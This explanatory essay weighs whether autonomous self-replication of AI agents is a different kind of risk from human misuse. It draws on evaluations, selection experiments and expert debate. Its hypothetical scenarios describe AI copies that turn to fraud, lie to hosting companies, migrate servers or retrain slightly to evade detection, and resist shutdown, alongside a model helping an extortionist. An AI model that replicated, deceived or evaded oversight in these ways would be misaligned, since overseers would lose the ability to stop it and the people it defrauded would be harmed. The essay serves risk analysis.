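# Does autonomous replication make AI risk different in kind from misuse?

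## What autonomous replication and misuse uplift mean

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to make working copies of itself on other machines and keep them running without human help. Writers on AI risk usually treat it separately from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. They disagree about whether replication is a different kind of danger or a familiar one with a new tool. The question became more pressing in October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic warned that self-replicating models may arrive soon. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, covers the same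 warning and judges the threat less novel than it seems.

Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a man in debt decides to extort a chain of dental clinics. He has never written malicious software, so he asks a language model for help. The model ranks the clinics by how badly they protect their records, drafts an email to trick a receptionist, and fixes his code when it breaks. He sends the email and collects the ransom himself.

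In the other case, a translator sets up an AI agent, a language model joined to software that lets it browse, run programs and spend money. She downloads the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and runs them on a rented server. She tells the agent to keep her business going, then loses interest. The agent takes translation jobs, pays the server bill from the earnings, rents a second server and runs a copy of the model there. A year later, four hundred copies are running, and some have switched to writing scam emails because it earns more.

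### The parts of autonomous replication

The fuller ability has a name, autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, which comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and formerly went by the name ARC Evals. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things unaided:

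- earn an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into more computing power
- set up its weights and supporting software on further machines, and make improvements to itself
- notice when a plan is failing and switch to a different one

The words "to the extent" make ARA a matter of degree. The agents of 2023 had little of it and completed only the easiest of twelve related tasks.

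The list does not include escape, which many people picture first. A system can meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left out theft on purpose because they wanted an assessment that would still hold if the weights had already leaked. In that case, the system would already have access to its weights, and criminals might have trained it further. This reasoning fits the translation agent well, since it never had to escape because its owner had downloaded the weights legally.

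A researcher at ARC Evals tried to define the threshold more exactly in the post *Autonomous replication and adaptation*. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with a machine for running code, internet access, a copy of its own weights and software, and some money. It passes if it can fund and create replicas with roughly the same starting resources, so that each replica could do the same again. It must also cope with ordinary changes in the world, such as Google changing its tests for telling people from bots, a cloud company blocking the kind of browsing agent in use, or a competitor releasing a similar e-book product and reducing the system's profits. To keep the test practical, the post requires growth only from one copy to a few and assumes that further growth would follow. That is a large assumption, because millions of copies would be harder to hide than a few.

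Neither version of the definition mentions harm. One explanation, from a comment under the essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, is that ARA began as a benchmark that roughly tracks other threats and is easier to measure, and readers later took it for a threat in its own right.

### Copying a model, copying an agent, renting more of a service

People use "replication" for at least three processes, which differ greatly in what they require of the system and in who can stop them.

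Copying the weights to new hardware is the most demanding form of replication. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. Running it requires several specialised chips and some engineering skill. One of the harder tasks in the ARC Evals post is to get a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, working efficiently across eight chips because it will not fit on one. Once the copy is running, it can keep running without any AI company's permission.

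An agent can also copy only its instructions and memory, while relying on a model hosted on a company's servers. The 2026 essay *Personality self-replicators* named this process. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one agent from another. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account at a hosting company to create a server, downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies its own files across and starts the new instance. The files are some twenty million times smaller than a terabyte of model weights, so they are trivial to copy.

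*Personality self-replicators* rates the danger from such an agent below that of copied weights, and compares it to computer viruses, because the agent depends on a model it doesn't control. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author stresses that the agent by default has to call a commercial model, whose provider can refuse to answer. The essay still expects this danger to arrive sooner than that of copied weights. The two processes become harder to tell apart as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, become good enough to run such agents.

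Renting more instances of a service is the easiest process to control. A firm that doubles its customers may run twice as many copies of a model, all on one account, and all of them stop when the firm stops paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes this kind of scaling from reproduction, which it defines as copying where each new instance can itself earn, adapt and reproduce.

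It is also unclear whether a copy is the same agent as the original. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, gives reason to doubt that copied weights alone would carry an agent's identity. The entity with coherent goals may also consist of shared memory, context or a group of subagents. Its goals may also refer to itself, in which case a copy's success would not advance the original's goals. Identity affects the size of the danger mainly through whether copies cooperate. Four hundred translation agents that pool their money and warn each other about investigators are more dangerous than four hundred that undercut each other for the same jobs.

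### Misuse uplift as a difference

Misuse uplift is the added chance or scale of harm that a person achieves by using an AI system, compared with the same person without it. In terms of chance,

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI).

Suppose the extortionist has a 2% chance of succeeding alone and a 6% chance with the model's help, and that success would cost the clinics $500,000. The uplift in the chance of success is four percentage points. The expected loss rises from $10,000 to $30,000, an uplift of $20,000 in expected harm. Many studies report uplift as a ratio, which here would be a threefold increase, but a ratio doesn't show how likely the harm was without the model.

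How much uplift a model provides depends on what the person has without the AI. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". By that definition, a model that repeats a library book provides no uplift. Organisations also use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and another.

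For a whole population of attackers, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break expected yearly damage into four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

AI can raise any factor in the formula. Efficacy uplift is the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for total attempts (attackers times attempts per attacker). In this formula, every attack begins with an attacker who decides to try. It has no separate factor for attacks that set off further attacks, so an analyst would have to count the damage from the later attacks as part of the damage from the first.

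A trial can also find no significant uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only internet access, and half also had leading language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. On one step, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, which suggests the models helped but falls just short of statistical significance. The models date from mid-2025, so the result doesn't limit how much current ones could help. This trial design has no obvious counterpart for replication. A trial can compare how the extortionist does with and without the model, but removing the model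 from the translation agent leaves nothing to compare.

### Five tests for a difference in kind

Any two dangers differ somehow, so "different in kind" needs a more definite meaning before anyone can argue over it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make this kind of claim about both autonomous replication and misuse. They write that autonomous replication "fundamentally changes the game", while other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks. But in their chapter on misuse, they also call AI-enabled bioweapons a "qualitatively different threat class", partly because germs copy themselves. Five tests make the comparison more specific: whose decision keeps the harm going, what limits its scale, whether anyone can call it off, whether the threat changes itself, and which safeguards work against it.

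Grey and Segerie count a harm as misuse when a human intends it, and the extortionist intends every step. If he stops, no more emails go out. The translator made one decision, a year ago, and it had nothing to do with copying or scams. Qu and colleagues call this pattern "launch-and-detach". They also show how a person might stay partly involved, by having the copies pay their earnings into a shared wallet from which the developer can take a profit and withhold funds. If the translator had kept such a wallet, the scams would continue partly with her permission.

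The extortionist's scale depends on his hours, his accomplices and his fear of arrest. When Murray and colleagues asked language models to play cyber experts, the simulated experts similarly cited police detection and a lack of infrastructure as reasons to expect only limited growth in attempts per attacker. The translation agent is limited instead by whether each copy can earn enough to pay its running costs and whether there is hardware to rent. Within those limits it can run for years, and Kinniment and colleagues think an evaluator must consider thousands or millions of copies. An extortionist who used engineered germs would also lose control of the scale, even without a replicating AI.

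Stopping a harm is different from undoing it. The police can arrest the extortionist and end the attacks, but the patients' records stay stolen. The translator can close the one server in her name, but the other 399 copies keep running. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their scale runs from deviations that people contain easily, through great damage that they can contain with difficulty, to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The translation agent meets the first half of that definition. Whether it meets the second depends on how easily hosting and payment companies could find 400 customers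 that look like small translation businesses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the bad outcome, in which a population of agents keeps running after its task ends and no party has the authority to shut it down everywhere.

The extortionist learns from his mistakes, but his model stays as its developer made it. The translation agent can change in two ways. It can solve problems, for instance by rewriting its own software after a ban. Its copies can also undergo selection. If their files come to differ, the versions that spread best become the most common, whether or not any copy planned it. *Personality self-replicators* points out that a mutation can be just an edit to a text file. Either process could have led to the turn to scams.

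Safeguards against the extortionist include a model that refuses him, a filter on his requests, a company that closes his account, and clinics that keep backups. The translation agent has no account with the model's developer, and no user whose requests a filter could catch. Qu and colleagues instead propose safeguards outside the agent: hosts could watch for odd patterns of automated server rental, and services could require proof that a customer is human. The two cases overlap, however. An extortionist with an open-weight model also has no account to close, and a clinic's spam filter will stop a fraudulent email whether a person or an agent wrote it.

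The tests can give conflicting results for the same case. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that replicate on their own initiative from AI worms, which are self-spreading malicious programs that people release on purpose and that use a model to choose their next move. A worm starts with a person who means harm, as the extortionist's attack does, but it may then resemble the translation agent on every other test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise allows that loss of control could result from people's deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give that first human decision.

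One view is that replication creates a different kind of risk, because a population that sustains, spreads and alters itself can keep doing harm after everyone involved has stopped wanting it. A second is that replication matters less than it seems, because AI systems able to survive and spread against opposition would already be able to do worse damage by other means. A third is that replication is another form of misuse, because people will build, release and profit from replicating systems, and that the response is to strengthen existing defences against criminals and malicious software.

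## The case that replication creates a different kind of risk

Grey and Segerie describe technology in general as "an amplifier of intentions". By their rough count, one person could harm five people with a rock, a hundred with a bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. Most misuse of AI fits this description. The extortionist intends to rob the clinics with or without a model, and the model makes him better at it. Grey and Segerie set autonomous replication apart because it "fundamentally changes the game", while other capabilities amplify existing risks. Copies running outside human oversight may have no human intention behind them to amplify.

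Kinniment and colleagues, who named ARA, wrote that a replicating system's activities could amplify both the harm people do with AI on purpose and the harm an AI system does when its own goals are badly wrong. They applied "amplify" to replication itself, while Grey and Segerie reserve the word for the other capabilities. A definition of replication therefore can't settle whether the risk differs in kind. The case that it does consists of four separate arguments: that nobody remains who could call off the harm, that the size of the harm becomes hard to bound, that replication may be irreversible, and that selection will favour copies that spread, whatever their makers wanted.

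### Nobody left to deter

The argument starts from the fact that societies limit deliberate harm mostly by acting on people. Police arrest an extortionist, the threat of prison deters others, and a friend may talk him out of it. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause partly to find where someone could intervene, and in misuse the obvious place is a human being. The second premise is that a replicating population carries on with no such person behind it. If the police arrested the translator, her agent's copies would go on sending scam emails.

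The second premise is true only after the agent is launched. Before that, someone has to download the weights, build the agent and give it a budget, and the law can threaten that person with punishment, as it can anyone else who handles something dangerous. But a law against extortion does little to deter a translator who has no plan to extort anyone. Deterring her would require rules against carelessness that she knew about.

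A running population of copies also still deals with people. Kinniment and colleagues mention that copies might pay humans to commit crimes. The police can arrest those humans, and a company can refuse to rent a server to a copy. But there is no longer one person who could end the whole thing by changing their mind. That is a real loss, though a smaller one than "nobody to deter" suggests.

### A risk that is hard to bound

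Before releasing a model, a developer can test how much it helps people with dangerous tasks and estimate the worst they might do with it. Kinniment and colleagues argue that such estimates become much harder once a system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because the system that does the harm may differ from the one the developer tested. Copies could spend their income on running faster, fine-tune themselves (train further on chosen material), write better software to run on, and perhaps train more capable successors. They might get better at something the original did badly, such as designing biological weapons. Even crimes that need little skill, such as blackmail, could do great damage if enough copies committed them.

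The argument assumes that copies can obtain resources and turn them into new abilities, and that nobody outside is measuring the result. If all of that holds, the inputs to the formula for expected damage from cyberattacks (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage per success) would no longer be fixed. The number of attempts this year would depend on the resources the copies obtained last year, and the chance of success would depend on what they had learned since.

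Much of this is already true of open-weight models in human hands. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their tests put no upper limit on the risk from a model, because people could later fine-tune it, write better software around it or build tools for it. A developer who publishes weights can no longer rely on such a limit, whether or not the model can replicate. Replication removes the need for skilled people to make the improvements, so progress no longer depends on how many of them there are or how long they are willing to work. That could be an enormous change in scale, but on its own it only adds to an uncertainty that evaluators already face.

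### The point of no return

Segerie made the argument about irreversibility in the 2024 essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. In the essay's scenario, someone publishes or leaks a model capable of ARA, and the file circulates on sharing networks, where nobody can delete it. Copies hide or lie dormant on private computers, and the population can spread again if it survives in even one place. Selection then favours greater capability and stronger self-preservation, and humans gradually lose control.

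Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%, but only for systems with what he calls full adaptation. These could resist shutdown and evade detection, for example by retraining themselves slightly so that a search for their exact file finds nothing. He expects earlier systems, which copy themselves but adapt poorly, to be "very dumb" and possibly stoppable, though he is unsure how competently society would respond. He does not expect the first capable systems to kill everyone, and he thinks loss of control would come long before extinction.

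The 60% is Segerie's personal judgement, with no calculation behind it. It is also conditional on the systems being able to hide and resist shutdown. Such systems are, more or less by definition, hard to shut down, so the figure mainly reflects Segerie's view of what a population of them would go on to do, and is little guide to how likely anyone is to build one.

Some of the irreversibility comes from publishing the weights and would exist without replication. Published weights can't be deleted even if extortionists are the only people who use the model. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a person has to decide to commit each new crime. A replicating population continues to cause harm without anyone making that decision again.

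Copies that nobody could get rid of would also not necessarily be a catastrophe. Segerie himself acknowledges that the number of copies may level off, leaving something like an endemic virus. The investor Elad Gil, who distinguishes the risks of AI as a tool from those of AI as a competing species, thinks the second kind threatens human survival only once AI systems also control advanced robots. Until then, they act on the physical world largely through people, so a system that killed most people would lose its own means of running.

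### Selection among the copies

Grey and Segerie's remaining argument is that copies which evade detection better, earn money more efficiently or resist interference will displace the others, until the population is adapted to surviving and spreading and to little else that people care about. If this is right, it applies even when the first copy was harmless and its maker meant well.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection, which don't mention DNA or living things. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the differences to some degree.

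The translation agents can show how this works. Suppose that in 4 of the 400 copies, a line in the instruction file has changed, so that they move to a new server under a new name every month. Hosting companies close ordinary copies about as fast as these multiply, so each ordinary copy leaves one running copy a month later, on average. Each altered copy leaves 1.2. If p is the altered share of the population this month, next month's share is

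p′ = 1.2p / (1.2p + 1.0(1 − p)).

Starting from 1%, the altered share reaches 8% after a year, 45% after two years and 88% after three. Because this growth depends on inheritance, the altered line would never spread if new copies started from the translator's original file instead of their parent's.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the general case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, there will be many AI systems, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy the features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection will hold. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances would apply to advanced AI systems.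 The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, defines "selfish" narrowly as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, which requires no feelings or motives. Hendrycks was considering competition between companies and between militaries, in which people copy the systems, so his version of the argument doesn't require autonomous replication.

### Do copied weights vary enough?

Copying a file normally produces an identical file, and selection can't change a population of identical copies. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because, although some spread better than others, they have no source of mutations.

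In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether copied weights could evolve if the copying introduced errors. He used tiny models of about 10,000 weights, confined to a sealed software environment. Each model wrote a short program that copied the model's weights, changed a few of them at random and saved the result as a child. The program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better controllers had more children. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

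The models hardly improved. The original handled half of the blocks correctly, and its working descendants averaged only 57 to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because random changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve populations avoided this because, in each, two stray characters turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Their copies were then exact, so they stopped producing broken children but could no longer evolve. When Hintze changed the rules so that an unaltered child counted as a failure, all 80 further populations died out.

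Hintze also tried a method that avoids copying the weights. A real pre-trained language model with 0.6 billion parameters generated text and trained a new "child" model on it. After about two days on a rented high-end chip, the child had recovered around a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 children more thoroughly would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. For now, evolving large models through their weights looks like a poor approach, whether by random mutation or by teaching.

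But an agent consists of more than its weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran 20 agents on the same unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic problem. New agents replaced those that ran out of money, using reworded versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

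In one market, the agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, they paid for every token, or fragment of text, they produced, but not for wrong answers. They produced half as much text, and accuracy fell to 10%. By the end, some prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The market didn't reward wrong answers. Accuracy fell because the model calculates badly when it doesn't write out its working. The agents had no memory, feedback or information about the payment rules, so none of them could have been scheming. In a comparison group where agents disappeared at random, accuracy didn't fall, so rewording the prompts can't by itself explain the drop.

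Selection can therefore change how a population of agents behaves while the weights stay identical, and it can introduce traits that nobody asked for. But Pilgrim and colleagues arranged the selection themselves, using software that removed the losers and copied the winners. The software also made every new prompt differ from its parent's, so no lineage could stop mutating, unlike in Hintze's experiment, where all twelve populations did. Neither experiment tested agents that control their own copying while defenders keep changing their methods. Exact copying would be a weakness for such agents, because a method that caught one copy would catch them all.

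Hintze also describes a route he did not test, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on text that the copy inherits and can alter. The self-improving copies that Kinniment and colleagues describe might do something close to this. So the objection that copies have identical weights holds for a system that only copies its model file, but it is much weaker for agents that keep notes, edit their instructions and train their successors.

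### When no human does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks on different grounds. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this doesn't imply AI systems will become selfish. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw, and developers try to weed out deceitful ones. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems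 to be lethal.

This is a good reply to a claim about markets, but it doesn't reassure us about autonomous replication, as the critics themselves acknowledge. They write that systems that copied themselves without human supervision would "go feral". Given some source of variation, those systems could then come under natural selection, with the dangers Hendrycks described. The reply depends on who controls reproduction, and autonomous replication changes that. Two careful critics of the selection argument therefore draw a line in the same place as Grey and Segerie. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026) endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though it otherwise plays down fears of AI domination.

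In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researcher Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, read the paper as treating evolvable AI as "a distinct class of risk", but object that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurements. They want risk assessments to examine the model's abilities and also check whether the whole system of agents around it meets the conditions for evolution.

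Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent systems that had escaped human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. But they also point out that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from, so selection can also act on designed variation. If every translation agent designs its successors with care, but some design for better translation and others for more copies, then after enough rounds most of the population will descend from the second group. Foresight prevents this only if the agents agree on a goal and can stop any that pursue a different one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats such a process as a form of evolution in which the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants.

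Researchers still disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would get. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to control evolving AI to the use of antibiotics: any measure that is not fully effective spares the systems best able to evade it, and those then multiply. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts this and agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race that neither side finally wins. Some computer viruses already rewrite their own code, yet decades of malicious software have caused nothing truly catastrophic. Parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Defenders would also have obedient AI systems of their own to help hunt the feral ones.

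Boudry also thinks that a drive for self-preservation would need either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The coronavirus behind the 2020 pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the development of AI. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, so AI systems trained to be docile might stay fairly docile after escaping. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that human control may not last. People can judge complex systems only by their behavior, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. A deceptive system might also gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation, and its evolution would then be outside human control.

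The market experiment counts against Boudry on the speed of selection. Twenty-five rounds were enough for a drastic change because the model could already give terse answers, and selection only had to find the wording that brought them out. Boudry stresses that language models readily produce deceptive text when deception fits the story. He calls this the mere appearance of deception because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In a replicating population it would, because a copy whose instructions led it to lie convincingly to a hosting company would leave more copies than an honest one. Selection wouldn't have to build the ability to lie from scratch. It is far less clear whether selection could produce a lasting, unified drive for dominance in this way, and neither experiment addresses that.

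### Engineered germs as a test case

A person who deliberately releases an engineered virus is misusing biology, and also misusing AI if AI helped design the virus. But the resulting outbreak resembles a replicating AI population in almost every respect discussed so far. It continues even if the attacker repents or dies the next day, and nobody can predict how far it will spread. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Viruses also meet Lewontin's conditions much better than copied weights do, because they mutate as they reproduce.

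Grey and Segerie call AI-enabled bioweapons qualitatively different from conventional weapons, partly because germs spread and partly because of cost. Developing a new virus might cost around $100,000, compared with more than $1 billion for a vaccine. But if a form of misuse can be different in kind, then replication can't be different in kind from misuse as a whole. The four arguments distinguish harms that spread by themselves from harms that someone has to keep committing. Engineered germs and autonomous replication belong to the first group, and the dental extortionist's crimes belong to the second.

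Germs also replicate, so the case for a different kind of risk depends on what a replicating AI could do that a germ can't. The best candidate is planning. A virus mutates by accident and can adapt to a vaccine only after people start using it, whereas an agent could read about a coming crackdown on automated accounts and move its copies beforehand. Grey and Segerie note that other technologies don't actively resist attempts to limit their effects, and that AI systems might keep many varied backups of themselves in case people switched some off. An agent can also change its method altogether. A flu virus goes on causing flu, but the translation agents took up fraud when it paid better and could take up blackmail next.

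Copies could also quickly share what they learn. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, pointed out in announcing the work on evolvable AI that such systems could inherit traits acquired during operation and improve by design, without waiting for chance mutations. An agent that found a way past an identity check could send the method to every other copy the same day. Boudry and Friederich count this kind of sharing as a departure from classic Darwinian evolution because it mixes lines of descent and weakens selection, but the sharing would still make the population more dangerous.

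Germs have some advantages over a replicating AI. They live in bodies, which they use for free and nobody can switch off, while a large model needs specialised chips that someone owns. A virus also kills without having to persuade, pay or defraud anyone. A replicating AI that planned badly would therefore be easier to deal with than a dangerous virus. One that planned well enough to stay ahead of its pursuers would be worse than any germ, but planning that good would be dangerous even in a system that had never copied itself.

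## The case that other dangers arrive before replication matters

In the leading reply to Segerie's 2024 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that ARA is "just not a very compelling threat model". He agreed that a superintelligence copying itself around the internet would be terrible, but he doubted the threat from systems about as capable as people, or slightly more so. He expected such systems to be hunted and short of compute if they operated on their own, and he worried more about the AI systems that people deploy on purpose.

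### Life as an outlaw

Ngo pictures replicating systems on the fringes of society, where people keep trying to find them and shut them down. While hiding, they have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. A population that grew large enough to spend large sums would also have to fool the police and anyone else who scrutinizes large businesses.

Suppose the four hundred translation agents earn enough this year to pay for their servers. Next year, their competitors will have a newer model that translates better for less money, so the agents will have to cut their prices. If they stay with the old model, their income may no longer cover the server bill, but renting hundreds of machines to train a better one would make them easier to notice.

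People will also be running millions of other AI systems on purpose. Some may be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, and people will give them sensitive work, including AI research. Ngo finds these systems much more worrying than AIs that replicate on their own. They already have hardware and access, so they don't have to pose as a small business to get them.

Some people who take replication more seriously accept much of this argument. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher who joined the discussion, thought that human-level rogue systems might be difficult to shut down completely. But he agreed that they were unlikely to compete with organisations that have many more chips, unless something like a slowdown or regulation held those organisations back. He added that he was not defending the idea that fairly dumb agents would cause a massive disaster by copying themselves.

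The weakest part of Ngo's argument is the claim that the systems must keep pace with the leading companies. That is only necessary for a system that hopes to overpower those companies. A system that robs dental clinics only has to get past the clinics' defenses, so the argument still allows for a lot of harm short of catastrophe. Ngo more or less grants this. When Segerie described a permanent nuisance that kills some people, Ngo called it "incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI". Ngo may be right about the size of the harm, but a small harm can still be one that nobody is able to stop.

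Segerie agreed with Ngo that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but he expects most of the improvement in the copies to come from people. Open-source developers already look for ways to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and they will want good autonomous agents because such agents are useful. A replicating population could switch to the newest open-weight model without doing its own research. It would still trail the leading companies by as much as open-weight models do, and the people hunting it could download the same model.

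### A measure that people took for a threat

Ngo says evaluators meant ARA mainly as a benchmark, which would explain why they put so much work into testing for replication even if it isn't the main danger. He adds that "Paul" expressed regret to him about how far people now treat ARA as a threat. This is evidently Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center housed the team that became METR.

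Nobody can safely test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but evaluators can use the benchmark to test whether it can rent a server and install software on it. An AI system that caused a catastrophe by acting alone would presumably need skills at least that good, so if a model fails these easier tasks, evaluators can mostly rule out that it could do so. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended ARA on these grounds as a reasonable threshold for roughly bounding danger.

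Failing a replication test can help show that a model is safe, but a model that passes may still be far from dangerous. Ngo considered ARA "quite a low bar", consisting of tasks most people could do, and thought the more plausible threats involved hacking at or above expert level. Greenblatt thought ARA required the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that he was probably right. On this view, GLM-5.2's replication in Anthropic's simplified tests is worrying because evaluators have lost an easy way to show that a model is safe and now need harder tests to do so.

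Failing at ARA never ruled out misuse, because a chatbot that couldn't rent a server might still explain a dangerous procedure to a chemist. Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems could also do serious damage inside a company that gave them wide access to its computers with few controls, even if they would be helpless outside it.

METR has moved some way towards treating replication as secondary. According to an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur (*METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*), METR gave lower priority to a test threshold specific to rogue replication and focused on adaptation and general autonomy. It did so even though it thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy groups of rogue agents.

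### The argument as a conditional

Let D be the lowest level of capability at which AI could cause a catastrophe through ordinary deployment or misuse. Let R be the lowest level at which it could cause one through replication. The core of Ngo's argument is then:

if D < R, replication adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

The reasoning is that when D is lower, the world faces the dangers of deployment and misuse first. Either a catastrophe happens before replication matters, or people learn how to prevent one. Some of what they learn, such as how to secure computers against expert attackers, will also hold back replicating systems.

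R is much higher than the level at which a system can copy itself. The translation agent can copy itself but is far from being able to cause a catastrophe. Successful replication in a test therefore doesn't refute the argument. To refute it, someone would have to show that a replicating population could do catastrophic harm with less capability than a deployed system or a human criminal would need.

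This could happen, for example, if many copies of a model make up for a lack of skill, as Kinniment and colleagues feared with blackmail. R would then depend on how large the population could grow, and a mediocre model might be enough.

Safeguards could also raise D. A company can screen requests to its model, check who its users are and monitor its agents, but nobody does this for a copy running on its own server. The November 2026 launch page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are the same underlying model, shows how much can depend on these controls. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If the safeguards work well, a copy outside the company's control might do more harm than the model does in service. However, leaked weights would also help human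 criminals, who don't need the model to be able to support itself.

The conclusion could also fail even if D is lower than R, because replication might make some other danger harder to fix. The gap between the two levels might also be too short to be useful. If capability rises by g a year, the second danger arrives (R − D)/g years after the first. If that interval is two years at the old rate of progress, doubling the rate shortens it to one year, and defences that take two years to build will come too late for both dangers.

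### Biological weapons

Engineered germs are the standard example of catastrophic misuse, so biology is a natural place to look for D. The best controlled evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found that the models gave novices no significant benefit. But only nine participants in the whole trial finished the core sequence of tasks, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

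Participants who had the models did better than those without them at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Refusals don't explain the modest effect, because the participants used versions without the usual safety filters. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which partly explains it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

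Developers think their models have since become more dangerous, at least in skilled hands. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the company's higher threshold, which covers novel ones. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" attackers with ample resources.

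Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model to write research reports, some of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

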